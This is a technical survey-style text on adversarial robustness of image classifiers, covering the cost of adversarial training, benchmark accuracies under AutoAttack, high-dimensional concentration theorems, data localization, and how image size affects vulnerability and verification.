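A weak attack can make adversarial training fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images made with single large steps of the fast gradient sign method, the networks learned to classify those images correctly but showed no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large enough, since small ones trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label.

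The repeated search takes up most of the computation in adversarial training. With seven PGD steps per image, as on CIFAR-10, each update needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by doing most of the training on images shrunk to 112 pixels a side with a one-step attack, then a short period at 224 pixels with three steps. In a test on ImageNet, shrinking the images cut the computation of the long first stage by three quarters and lowered the final accuracy under 20 steps of PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%.

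Brau and colleagues point out that the attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the loss it is meant to control. It therefore does not certify that the network is robust, even on the training images.

### How robust are the best networks?

The table lists the highest accuracies under AutoAttack for each test. It omits the MeanSparse entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 because there is a better attack than AutoAttack against that model.

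| Images | Limit | Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, leaderboard | l-infinity, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, outside the leaderboard | l-infinity, 4/255 | one-billion-parameter network of Wang and colleagues | 71.0% |

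The first figure is from RobustBench, and the next two are from *VanillaBench*, which collected RobustBench's results in July 2026. Both MeanSparse figures are plain AutoAttack results, so an attack adapted to the method might lower them by a few points, as one did elsewhere. Wang and colleagues trained their network on about a billion images from the web and tested it on the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses. The newest entry on the leaderboard is from 2024, so these records may reflect a lack of new submissions as much as a limit on what is possible.

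More computation would improve robustness, but slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), the source of the network in the first row, estimates that matching people on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. In a small study, people got only about 90% of the AutoAttack images right, because roughly a tenth of the perturbed images no longer fitted their original labels. Such images account for part of the gap between 74% and 100%.

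### What a failed search leaves open

Finding one bad direction is an optimisation problem that the gradient makes tractable, even with 150,528 inputs. Anyone can confirm a success by running the network once on the perturbed image. Athalye and colleagues note that the defender has a different kind of task, which is to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack refutes the defence.

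If AutoAttack fails to change the network's label for an image, it has tested roughly 7,000 points, far fewer than the number of corners on the surrounding cube. Better step sizes and losses improve the choice of those points, but the label at every other point stays unknown unless something limits how fast the network's scores can change between points.

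## Would any classifier be vulnerable in high dimensions?

If every possible classifier gave wrong labels to inputs close to most images, certification would fail on those images because no classifier would be robust there. Several theorems prove that this happens when data is spread evenly over a high-dimensional space. Natural images, however, occupy a vanishingly small part of the space, and the theorems give no information about data like that.

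### Nearly all of a sphere is close to any large part of it

On the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, a random point's coordinate along any fixed axis is typically about 1/√d in size, for the same reason that random directions are nearly perpendicular to the worst one. If the axis runs through the poles, a random point is therefore very near the equator when d is large. On an ordinary globe, the southern hemisphere and a strip reaching 0.01 north of the equator together cover 50.5% of the surface. At d = 150,528, they cover more than 99.9%.

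Almost every northern point is therefore a short step from the southern hemisphere. An isoperimetric inequality extends this to regions of any shape: among all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least when one adds every point within a distance ε. All but a share

√(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere then lies within ε of any region that covers half of it. This is concentration of measure.

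A good classifier is wrong on much less than half of its inputs, but *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that applying the same fact twice is enough. Suppose the errors cover 1% of the sphere at d = 150,528, and consider the points more than 0.0075 from every error. If these points covered half the sphere, more than 99% of the sphere would lie within 0.0075 of them. That is impossible, because the errors cover 1% of the sphere and are all further away. So at least half the sphere lies within 0.0075 of an error, and applying the fact again shows that more than 99% lies within 0.015 of one.

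On a sphere whose radius equals the length of a 224-by-224 colour image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, that distance is about two grey levels per number. The argument depends only on the size of the error region, not on its shape or the kind of classifier that produced it.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on a problem they could analyse completely. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points.

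They then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so its true class cannot change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

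Their theorem links the error rate on the inner sphere to the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. The distance can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and wherever they could measure both quantities, the errors were about as far away as the formula allows. On this problem, the networks were fragile because they made errors at all, and not because they put their errors in unusually bad places.

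A robust classifier is still possible. In any number of dimensions, one that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its output. A network with squaring units learned a boundary with no errors on either sphere when given unlimited training points.

With only a million training points, the same network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but adversarial examples existed. Its boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and well over half of them were outside the range a perfect classifier needs. A random point's score is close to the average of all 500, so the errors in individual coefficients mostly cancel out. A point near one of the ellipsoid's axes can be misclassified because its score depends mostly on a single coefficient, but random sampling almost never produces such a point.

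Gilmer and colleagues doubted that their bound carries over to real images. For MNIST, they constructed a region that contains 1% of the training images, and the average l2 distance from a training image to that region is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow errors to be about five times further away at a similar error rate.

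### A theorem for the cube of possible images

Images with values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a version of the result for it. It does not require the classifier to make any errors beforehand. Let U be the peak density of a class, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. If the classifier gives the class's label to no more than half the cube, a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance e, with probability at least

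1 − U · exp(−πe²) / (2πe).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.)

For U = 1 and e = 1, the probability is 99.3%. The dimension does not appear in the formula, but an l2 distance of 1, spread evenly over an image's numbers, changes each number less as the dimension grows. The change per number is about nine grey levels for an MNIST digit, less than five for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and two thirds of one level for a 224-by-224 colour image.

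The proof stretches each axis of the cube until evenly spread values become normally distributed. One standard deviation in the stretched space corresponds to a distance of at most 0.4 in the cube, so 2.5 standard deviations correspond to at most about 1. For normal data, a region with a flat boundary grows least when expanded by a given distance, so less than 0.7% of the cube is more than 1 away from a region that fills half of it. Safe images must lie in that remainder, and a class with peak density U can have at most U times 0.7% of its images there.

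The strength of the bound now depends on U, which equals 1 only for a class whose images are pure static, with every number random and independent of the rest. A class spread evenly over a share v of the cube has U = 1/v. With ten classes that each fill a tenth of the cube, the bound at e = 1 is still 93%. For a class that fills less than 1/145 of the cube, the bound drops below zero and gives no information.

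A class can easily be that small. If every number in its images stays within half of the brightness range, the class fills at most 2^(−d) of the cube, so U is at least 2^d. The bound is then informative only for perturbations that change each number by about 0.47, or nearly half the full range. This holds at any high dimension, because the growth of U cancels the advantage the attacker gains from more numbers.

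The theorem is also weak for l-infinity perturbations. The formula is the same, with e as the largest single change, and at 8/255 the bound it gives is below zero even for static. Shafahi and colleagues note that better proofs would not help much, since some regions do grow this slowly. One example is a classifier that checks only whether one chosen pixel is brighter than 0.5. On 94% of static images, an l-infinity change of 8/255 cannot change its label, however many other pixels there are.

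Shafahi and colleagues looked for an effect of U by comparing two datasets of nearly equal dimension, MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 numbers) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's more varied images, which should have a lower peak density. But they did not measure U, and CIFAR-10 is harder to classify, so the comparison mainly shows that dimension alone does not determine vulnerability.

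### Other routes to the same conclusion

Instead of a limit on density, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a smooth generator that turns k independent normal numbers into an image, as some image-generating networks do. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, and no class makes up more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images have a differently labelled image within a distance of 2L. The generator can also produce this second image, so an attacker does not need to search outside the data distribution to find it.

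The size of a perturbation relative to the image depends on k, the number of independent factors behind the images, and not on the number of pixels. If the generator is scaled so that a typical image has length √k, and L = 1, then a distance of 2L is a fifth of the image's length for k = 100, which would be plainly visible, and 2% for k = 10,000. The theorem also applies to any way of sorting the images into classes, including the way people do it. So if human vision is robust to small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many independent inputs, as the paper points out.

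The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues applies to any classifier with some initial error, provided that measure concentrates in the data space. Many standard spaces meet this condition, including any whose points consist of d independent numbers. In those spaces, changing on the order of √d of the numbers is enough to reach an error from most points. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether images meet the condition to later work.

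That later work searched real datasets for a region that contains a given share of the images but is close to as few of the others as possible. A classifier could in principle make all its errors inside such a region. Only images in or near the region would then be vulnerable, so concentration does not force any greater vulnerability. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) ran this search on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that, in most settings, the best trained networks were much less robust than this limit allows.

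*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found better regions by searching among those with a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, its hypothetical classifier fails on 6.3% of images, compared with 18.1% for the one based on the best region from 2019 and about 26% for the most robust trained network. The paper concludes that concentration of measure "is not an important factor" in the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets. But its hypothetical classifier is defined to be correct everywhere outside the chosen region, and the paper leaves open whether any training method could produce such a classifier.

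A region chosen for its convenient position may also be nothing like the errors networks make, which tend to include images people find hard to label. When *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) required the region to have a realistic amount of such ambiguity, the estimated limit on robustness fell in every setting it considered. The 6.3% is therefore probably too optimistic, but the size of the error depends on which mistakes one regards as unavoidable.

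### Robustness requires data that fill very little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. Their answer is localization: nearly all of a class has to fit inside a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−a·d), for some rate a. (They call this property "concentration", but it is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which is strong when data are spread evenly.)

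When images are scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1, a classifier can withstand l2 perturbations of size e on nearly all of the data only if at least one class is localized at a rate of e or more. If the classes are equally common, every class must be localized at such a rate.

An image is safe only if it lies inside the region with its label, at least e from the edge. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its edge, so safe images can occupy only a tiny part of it. Removing the outer 1% of a d-dimensional ball's radius leaves 0.99^d of its volume, which is 0.04% at MNIST's dimension and about 4 parts in 10^14 at CIFAR-10's. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on the volumes of expanded shapes, gives a similar limit for a region of any shape inside the ball.

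Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition, which allows only a small share of each class to lie within 2e of the other classes' sets. When both conditions hold, a robust classifier exists. It labels every point within e of a class's set as that class, and it can fail only on the few images that lie outside their own class's set or too close to another's.

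They illustrate this with a sphere on which one class is packed into a small cap of radius 0.1 and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The first class is so dense at the centre of the cap that the impossibility theorem for the sphere gives no information. A flat cut along the cap's edge is a robust classifier. The first class's points lie at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 from the cap's centre, so a perturbation of 0.01 can push only a tenth of them across the edge, whatever the dimension.

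Pal and colleagues take the robustness of human vision as evidence that natural images are localized. They also built a classifier with provable guarantees for data close to a few low-dimensional flat subspaces and tested it on MNIST. The theory assumes that clean training images lie exactly on those subspaces, but photographs do not.

### How localized are real images?

Goradel and colleagues estimated localization rates directly for three image collections, after shrinking the images to several sizes. VegSeed contains photographs of vegetable seeds, Food-30 contains photographs of food, and ResynthDB contains pictures from ten image generators, where the classifier has to tell the generators apart.

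For each class, they measured how much room its images take up. They rotated the axes to match the class's main directions of variation, found the smallest box along those axes that contains every image, and multiplied the box's side lengths to get its volume. The rate is

λ = −ln(volume) / d.

At a rate of λ, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ), where e is the base of natural logarithms and a length of 1 is the full brightness range. The table gives the average rate over the classes in each collection.

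| Images | 32 x 32 | 48 x 48 | 64 x 64 | 96 x 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05 as the images grow. The volume falls faster than exponentially with dimension because the rate of decrease per dimension also rises.

A class that fits inside a box of volume exp(−λd) must have a peak density of at least exp(λd). If s is the per-pixel size of the perturbation, so that its l2 size is s√d, the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues becomes at best

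1 − exp(d(λ − πs²)) / (2πs√d).

When λ is larger than πs², the exponential is very large and the guarantee is far below zero. The bound can be informative only if s exceeds about √(λ/π), which is 0.50 for λ = 0.80 and 0.96 for λ = 2.91. The perturbations that fooled the networks of Goradel and colleagues were typically 0.01 or less per pixel. At that size, the theorem guarantees nothing even for the smallest images, and the bound falls further below zero as images grow.

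The rates are uncertain. A VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, which can vary in at most 299 directions, so its box would have zero width in every other direction and therefore zero volume. To avoid this, Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. Many of the box's side lengths must therefore reflect the editing more than natural variety among seeds.

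Part of the rise with image size may also come from the method. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, and there are not many more images than that, so the narrowest sides of the box look narrower than they are. With 30,000 independent, normally distributed samples, this error would add roughly 0.4 to the rate at the largest size and almost nothing at the smallest. Edited copies of the same photograph are not independent, so the real effect could be larger.

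These problems affect the trend but hardly change the conclusion about the theorem. For the bound to be informative at a per-pixel size of 0.01, the true rate would have to be below about 0.0003, which means a box whose typical side covers 99.97% of the brightness range. No plausible sampling error is that large. The same conclusion follows without a box, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, unlike those in static.

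### A robust classifier may exist and still be out of reach

The localization measurements remove one argument that vulnerability is inevitable, but they are not enough to show that a robust classifier exists. The positive theorem of Pal and colleagues also requires the classes to be well separated, and Goradel and colleagues regard checking this for real images as generally intractable. Their boxes measure the size of each class but not the distance between classes. In their attack experiments, smaller perturbations per pixel were enough to fool classifiers on larger images, even though localization was stronger.

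Zhao's (2026) survey of deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the sphere result a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Nobody has proved that every classifier of natural images must be vulnerable. Human vision suggests that a fairly robust classifier exists, but a network may not be able to learn one from a feasible amount of data and computation.

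A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn. Zhao describes artificial learning problems in which a robust classifier exists, the data contain enough information to identify it, and an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to find. Under Zhao's assumptions, no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can find the robust one. It is unknown whether natural images pose a problem of this kind.

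## What happens when the same images are made larger?

Enlarging an image adds input numbers without changing what the image shows, so researchers can raise the input dimension while keeping the task the same. Several groups have trained networks on the same images at several sizes. Ordinary networks usually misclassify larger images after a smaller change per pixel, as the theorems on random starting weights predict, but adversarial training can weaken or remove this trend. The l2 distance to a wrong label often rises with image size, even while the change per pixel needed to reach it falls.

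### Copied pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested their √d prediction on CIFAR-10 photographs. They enlarged them from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a square block. The largest versions have 64 times as many numbers as the originals but contain no extra information. For each size, they trained a series of convolutional networks, all with the same number of weights, using different strengths of adversarial training. They then attacked the networks using PGD with an l-infinity limit of about a fifth of a grey level, a fortieth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They measured vulnerability as the share of test images whose label the attack changed.

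With little or no adversarial training, the l1 norm of the loss gradient grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the increased vulnerability. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it. At first it reduced accuracy very little, but accuracy began to fall at about the training strength where the dependence on image size had nearly disappeared.

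Adversarially trained networks with the same accuracy were about equally vulnerable at all four image sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compare the effect to shrinking the images back to 32 pixels before classifying them. A network could produce this effect by averaging the copied pixels in each block, since an attacker would then gain nothing by making the copies differ.

Leftover starting weights in the first layer cannot explain the growth in this experiment. The networks for larger images used filters with inputs spaced further apart, so each filter covered a similar part of the picture at every size. At 256 pixels, the inputs were eight pixels apart, so each first-layer neuron received one copy from each block, and therefore the same numbers as the corresponding neuron in the 32-pixel network. The fully connected neurons described earlier, by contrast, gain new weights for every copied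 pixel.

### Average gradients predict average vulnerability

A large gradient shows that a network is vulnerable only if the first-order approximation holds, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, some with a penalty on the l1 or l2 norm of the gradient and others on adversarial images from one-step attacks or PGD. They plotted each network's vulnerability to perturbations of up to 1.3 grey levels against its average gradient norm. The points lay almost on a single curve, regardless of training method. Other attacks, including DeepFool, gave different levels of vulnerability but curves of much the same shape.

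The relation between vulnerability and gradient size also held for the enlarged images. It was nearly linear, with the same slope for images up to 128 pixels a side and a slightly lower slope at 256. Most of the extra vulnerability of the larger images therefore came with larger gradients.

These averages over many images do not bound the damage at any one image. On the 256-pixel photographs, the gradient at an image was on average half as large as the gradients around it. Estimating the rise in loss from the gradient at the image therefore gave about half the actual rise, even though the attack changed each pixel value by no more than a fifth of a grey level.

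After about 50 passes through the training set, gradient norms on the training images fell steadily and no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training. On test images, the norms rose as training continued and still grew like √d with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to the sensitivity they had before training when inputs are away from the training points. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. The cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes when a network is almost certain of the correct label, as it often is on training images.

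On the 256-pixel images, the test loss was lowest after about 40 passes through the training data. Training longer improved accuracy slightly but made networks with weak or no adversarial training considerably more vulnerable.

### Sensitivity learned from constant offsets

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) propose the gap between the input dimension and the intrinsic dimension as another reason why extra inputs could increase sensitivity. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which images close to a given one vary. Their estimates for CIFAR-10 range from 9 to 32, depending on the method, while its input dimension is 3,072.

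In one model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has its own constant offset in the directions in which its images do not vary. After training, a first-layer neuron's weights are a sum of multiples of training images, so they include these offsets. On ordinary images, the offsets only add a constant to the neuron's response, as a bias term would. But an attacker can change the response by moving an image along the offsets.

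Haldar and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the l2 or l-infinity perturbation needed to change a label shrinks as the gap grows, with the l-infinity size tending to zero. Because the offsets come from the data, smaller starting weights would not remove this sensitivity. They also argue that leftover starting weights, which Melamed and colleagues studied, matter only while training is incomplete, because if training continued indefinitely, the learned part of the weights would keep growing and the leftover part would become negligible beside it.

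The theorem covers few realistic datasets. It assumes that the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular and that there are fewer clusters than about a tenth of the intrinsic dimension. Even an intrinsic dimension of 32 allows only three clusters, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Haldar and colleagues still expect networks to become more vulnerable when the training images have a higher resolution than their useful detail requires.

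### Photographs with real detail

Unlike copied pixels, the extra detail in a sharper photograph can help a classifier, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated their experiment with real high-resolution images. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 groups, which gave them about 80,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels. They then shrank these images to make the smaller versions.

Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as before, but adversarial training now gave a much better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones. Shrinking every image before classifying it was a worse defence in this experiment than adversarial training at full size, which suggests that the number of inputs isn't the whole problem.

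*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks. They shrank high-resolution images from the three collections whose localization they had measured (VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB) to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. At each size they trained four designs: three convolutional networks (MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet) and a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures and captions from the web. Each design had one version with no defense and three others, defended by adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input or a denoising network.

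To estimate the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, they attacked each network using PGD with effectively no size limit and stopped as soon as the label changed. They measured perturbations by the mean squared change per input number, which is the square of the per-pixel size, and recorded the value at which 90% of the correctly classified images had changed label.

As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, this value for the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and 22-fold on ResynthDB. Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the input dimension rises. They also note that networks for larger images were usually more accurate on unperturbed images, so they could still give correct answers more often when perturbations were very small.

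### Smaller changes per pixel, longer distances

Whether larger images are easier to attack depends on how the change is measured. Enlarging them from 64 to 400 pixels a side raises the input dimension from 12,288 to 480,000, or 39-fold. If the l2 distance to a wrong label stayed the same, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold, because the same total squared change would be spread over 39 times as many numbers. A smaller fall means the l2 distance increased.

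For Food-30, the most robust network at every size was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its l2 distances at the smallest and largest sizes were

√(3.16 × 10⁻⁴ × 12,288) ≈ 2.0 and √(5.68 × 10⁻⁵ × 480,000) ≈ 5.2.

The attack therefore had to move the larger image more than two and a half times as far, although it changed each number less than half as much. The same conversion gives these figures for the most robust networks on all three collections.

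| Collection and measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, grey levels per number | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Food-30, l2 distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| VegSeed, grey levels per number | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| VegSeed, l2 distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| ResynthDB, grey levels per number | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ResynthDB, l2 distance | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

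In each collection, the l2 distance was greater at 400 pixels than at 64. The larger images are easier to attack by changing every pixel slightly, but harder to attack within a fixed l2 limit. If a network's l2 distances did not change with image size, its per-pixel tolerance would fall like 1/√d, following the √d law exactly. On Food-30, the best network's tolerance fell roughly like the fourth root of 1/d, which is about half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

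The rows for VegSeed and ResynthDB mix different network designs. The most robust VegSeed network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. Most of the fall in the mean squared change came between 64 and 128 pixels, where the design changed. From 128 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change for the ResNet-50 fell only 2.3-fold, while the number of inputs rose almost tenfold.

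Comparing the same design at 64 and 400 pixels avoids this problem. The table shows how many times smaller the mean squared change was at 400 pixels. Values above 39 mean that the l2 distance fell too.

| Design | Food-30, undefended | Food-30, adversarial training | ResynthDB, undefended | ResynthDB, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 14 | 92 | 342 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 132 | 235 |
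| EfficientNet | 14 | 13 | 8.4 | 23 |
| CLIP | 6.5 | 4.9 | 26 | 26 |

On Food-30, the l2 distance increased for all 16 combinations of design and defence, including those with JPEG compression and denoising. On ResynthDB, the MobileNet and ResNet-50 networks became less robust by both measures. The undefended ResNet-50's l2 distance fell from 0.29 to 0.16, and at 400 pixels the successful changes averaged 0.06 of a grey level per number. Saving the picture with whole-number brightness values would erase most changes that small.

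The task probably explains much of the difference. A ResynthDB classifier has to identify which generator made a picture, and the clues may include faint pixel-level traces that disappear when the picture is shrunk. A network given the full-size picture can use those traces, but an attacker can alter them with very small changes. Goradel and colleagues similarly suggest that size matters more where classification relies on weak cues.

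The training procedure for the defended networks also affects the comparison. During adversarial training, the attack used at most 200 steps of length 0.01. In the standard l2 version of PGD, where each step has a fixed length, this limits the perturbation to an l2 size of 2 for any image size. That is up to 4.6 grey levels per number at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400, so the networks for larger images were trained against weaker attacks per pixel. This may explain some of the fall in per-pixel robustness.

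All these distances are upper bounds, because a better attack could find shorter perturbations. This matters most for the networks defended by JPEG compression, because its rounding can obfuscate the gradient. One of these networks is the most robust on ResynthDB at 400 pixels.

### Networks that resize the image first

The CLIP networks resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so their encoder always receives 150,528 numbers. When the images were made larger, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended CLIP networks still fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB, which cannot be because the encoder received more inputs.

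Larger images do give the attacker more freedom. An attacker who edits a 64-pixel image chooses only 12,288 numbers, which the resizing step turns into smooth patterns in the 224-pixel image. The attacker therefore controls about 8% of the encoder's input dimensions. By the √(d/m) rule for random subspaces, the perturbation should have to be 3.5 times as long as one made with full control, which means a mean squared change 12 times as large. An attacker who edits a 256-pixel image has nearly full control. From 64 to 256 pixels, the mean squared change fell 3.6-fold on Food-30 and 10-fold on ResynthDB. The rule gives only a rough estimate here because smooth patterns are not a random subspace, but by that estimate the extra freedom could account for much of the fall. The larger originals also show more detail after resizing, which could change the encoder's response.

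### Choosing the wrong label

Goradel and colleagues also measured targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. These became easier per pixel on larger images too. At 64 pixels, targeted attacks needed an average mean squared change 3.5 to 3.8 times that of untargeted attacks. At 400 pixels, the ratio was 2.6 on Food-30 and 2.3 on VegSeed, but 3.9 on ResynthDB.

They prove that the extra distance needed for a targeted attack becomes negligible in high dimensions if each class has a bounded density over the cube of possible images and every label covers at least a fixed share of the cube. For 30 labels with equal shares, the extra l2 distance in their proof is about 1.0 at any dimension, so the amount per pixel shrinks as the image grows. Photographs violate the density condition, so the theorem does not explain the measurements on Food-30, where the extra l2 distance for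 a targeted attack rose from 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400.

### When larger images are more robust

Enlarging images does not have to make even an undefended classifier more fragile, and some experiments have found that it can increase robustness. As described earlier, fooling Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier took the same change per pixel on enlarged digits as on the originals. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and trained ordinary networks at each size. Against the fast gradient sign method, a version of it with a random start, and PGD, the share of correctly classified images that kept their label first rose with image size and then fell.

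Sun and colleagues attribute the poor robustness at small sizes to overfitting, since accuracy on unperturbed test images was also lower there. Very small images may also lack the detail that separates the classes. The initial rise did not appear under Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, the strongest of the four, so it may depend on the kind of attack as well as the network.

Stronger evidence comes from adversarially trained ImageNet networks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained several networks on images of 224 by 224 pixels and tested them, without further training, at sizes from 192 to 384. They expected an l-infinity attack with a fixed limit to become stronger as the image grew, because it can change more pixel values by the same amount. Yet every network's accuracy under attack peaked at 256 or 288 pixels, at 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points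 above its accuracy at 224.

The table shows their results for ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional network, under AutoAttack. The last two columns show the accuracy under attack divided by the accuracy without it, which is the share of correctly classified images that the network still classified correctly when attacked.

| Pixels a side | No attack | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Survived 4/255 | Survived 8/255 |
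|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% | 72% | 40% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% | 74% | 40% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% | 75% | 40% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% | 74% | 38% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% | 73% | 36% |

At 4/255, about three quarters of the correctly classified images survived at every size from 224 pixels up. Most of the gain in robust accuracy therefore came from classifying more unperturbed images correctly. At 8/255, the share that survived fell for images larger than 256 pixels, and robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower at 320 pixels than at 224.

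Even so, the loss is much smaller than the √d law would imply. A 320×320 image has about twice as many input values as a 224×224 one. If the network's tolerance per pixel shrank like 1/√d, a limit of 4/255 on the larger image would do as much damage as 5.7/255 on the smaller one. The network's accuracy on the smaller images was 56.1% under a limit of 4/255 and 43.8% under 6/255, so the law predicts roughly 46% for the larger images, but the measured accuracy was 56.6%. This agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that strong enough adversarial training can remove the dependence on size, though here the size changed only at test time and over a much narrower range.

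Singh and colleagues regard an l2 attack with an unchanged limit as weaker on larger images, so they raised the limit in proportion to the image's side length, from 2 at 224 pixels. This kept the average change per pixel the same. Larger images then brought only marginal gains in robust accuracy.

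## Why is it so costly to prove that no direction fails?

Finding one damaging perturbation often takes only a few gradient steps, but proving that none exists means ruling out every point in the allowed region around an image. This task is finite for a ReLU network because the network consists of finitely many linear pieces, each about as easy to check as a linear classifier, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Verifiers for large networks avoid checking every piece by computing a guaranteed limit on the network's output scores. That limit is usually too loose to prove much unless training has kept it tight.

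### A network made of linear pieces

As long as no ReLU switches on or off, a network's scores are a linear function of the input. When a ReLU switches, the scores follow a different linear function, so each combination of on and off units has its own region of the input space. Inside a region, finding the smallest margin under an l-infinity limit is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. An exact proof has to account for every region that the allowed perturbations reach.

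In a single layer of 100 ReLUs with two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. The plane starts as one region, and each line adds another, as does each crossing of two lines, so there are at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions. With more inputs, the lines become flat surfaces and the maximum number of regions rises quickly.

| Inputs | Largest possible number of regions for 100 ReLUs |
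|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 5 | about 79 million |
| 10 | about 19 trillion |
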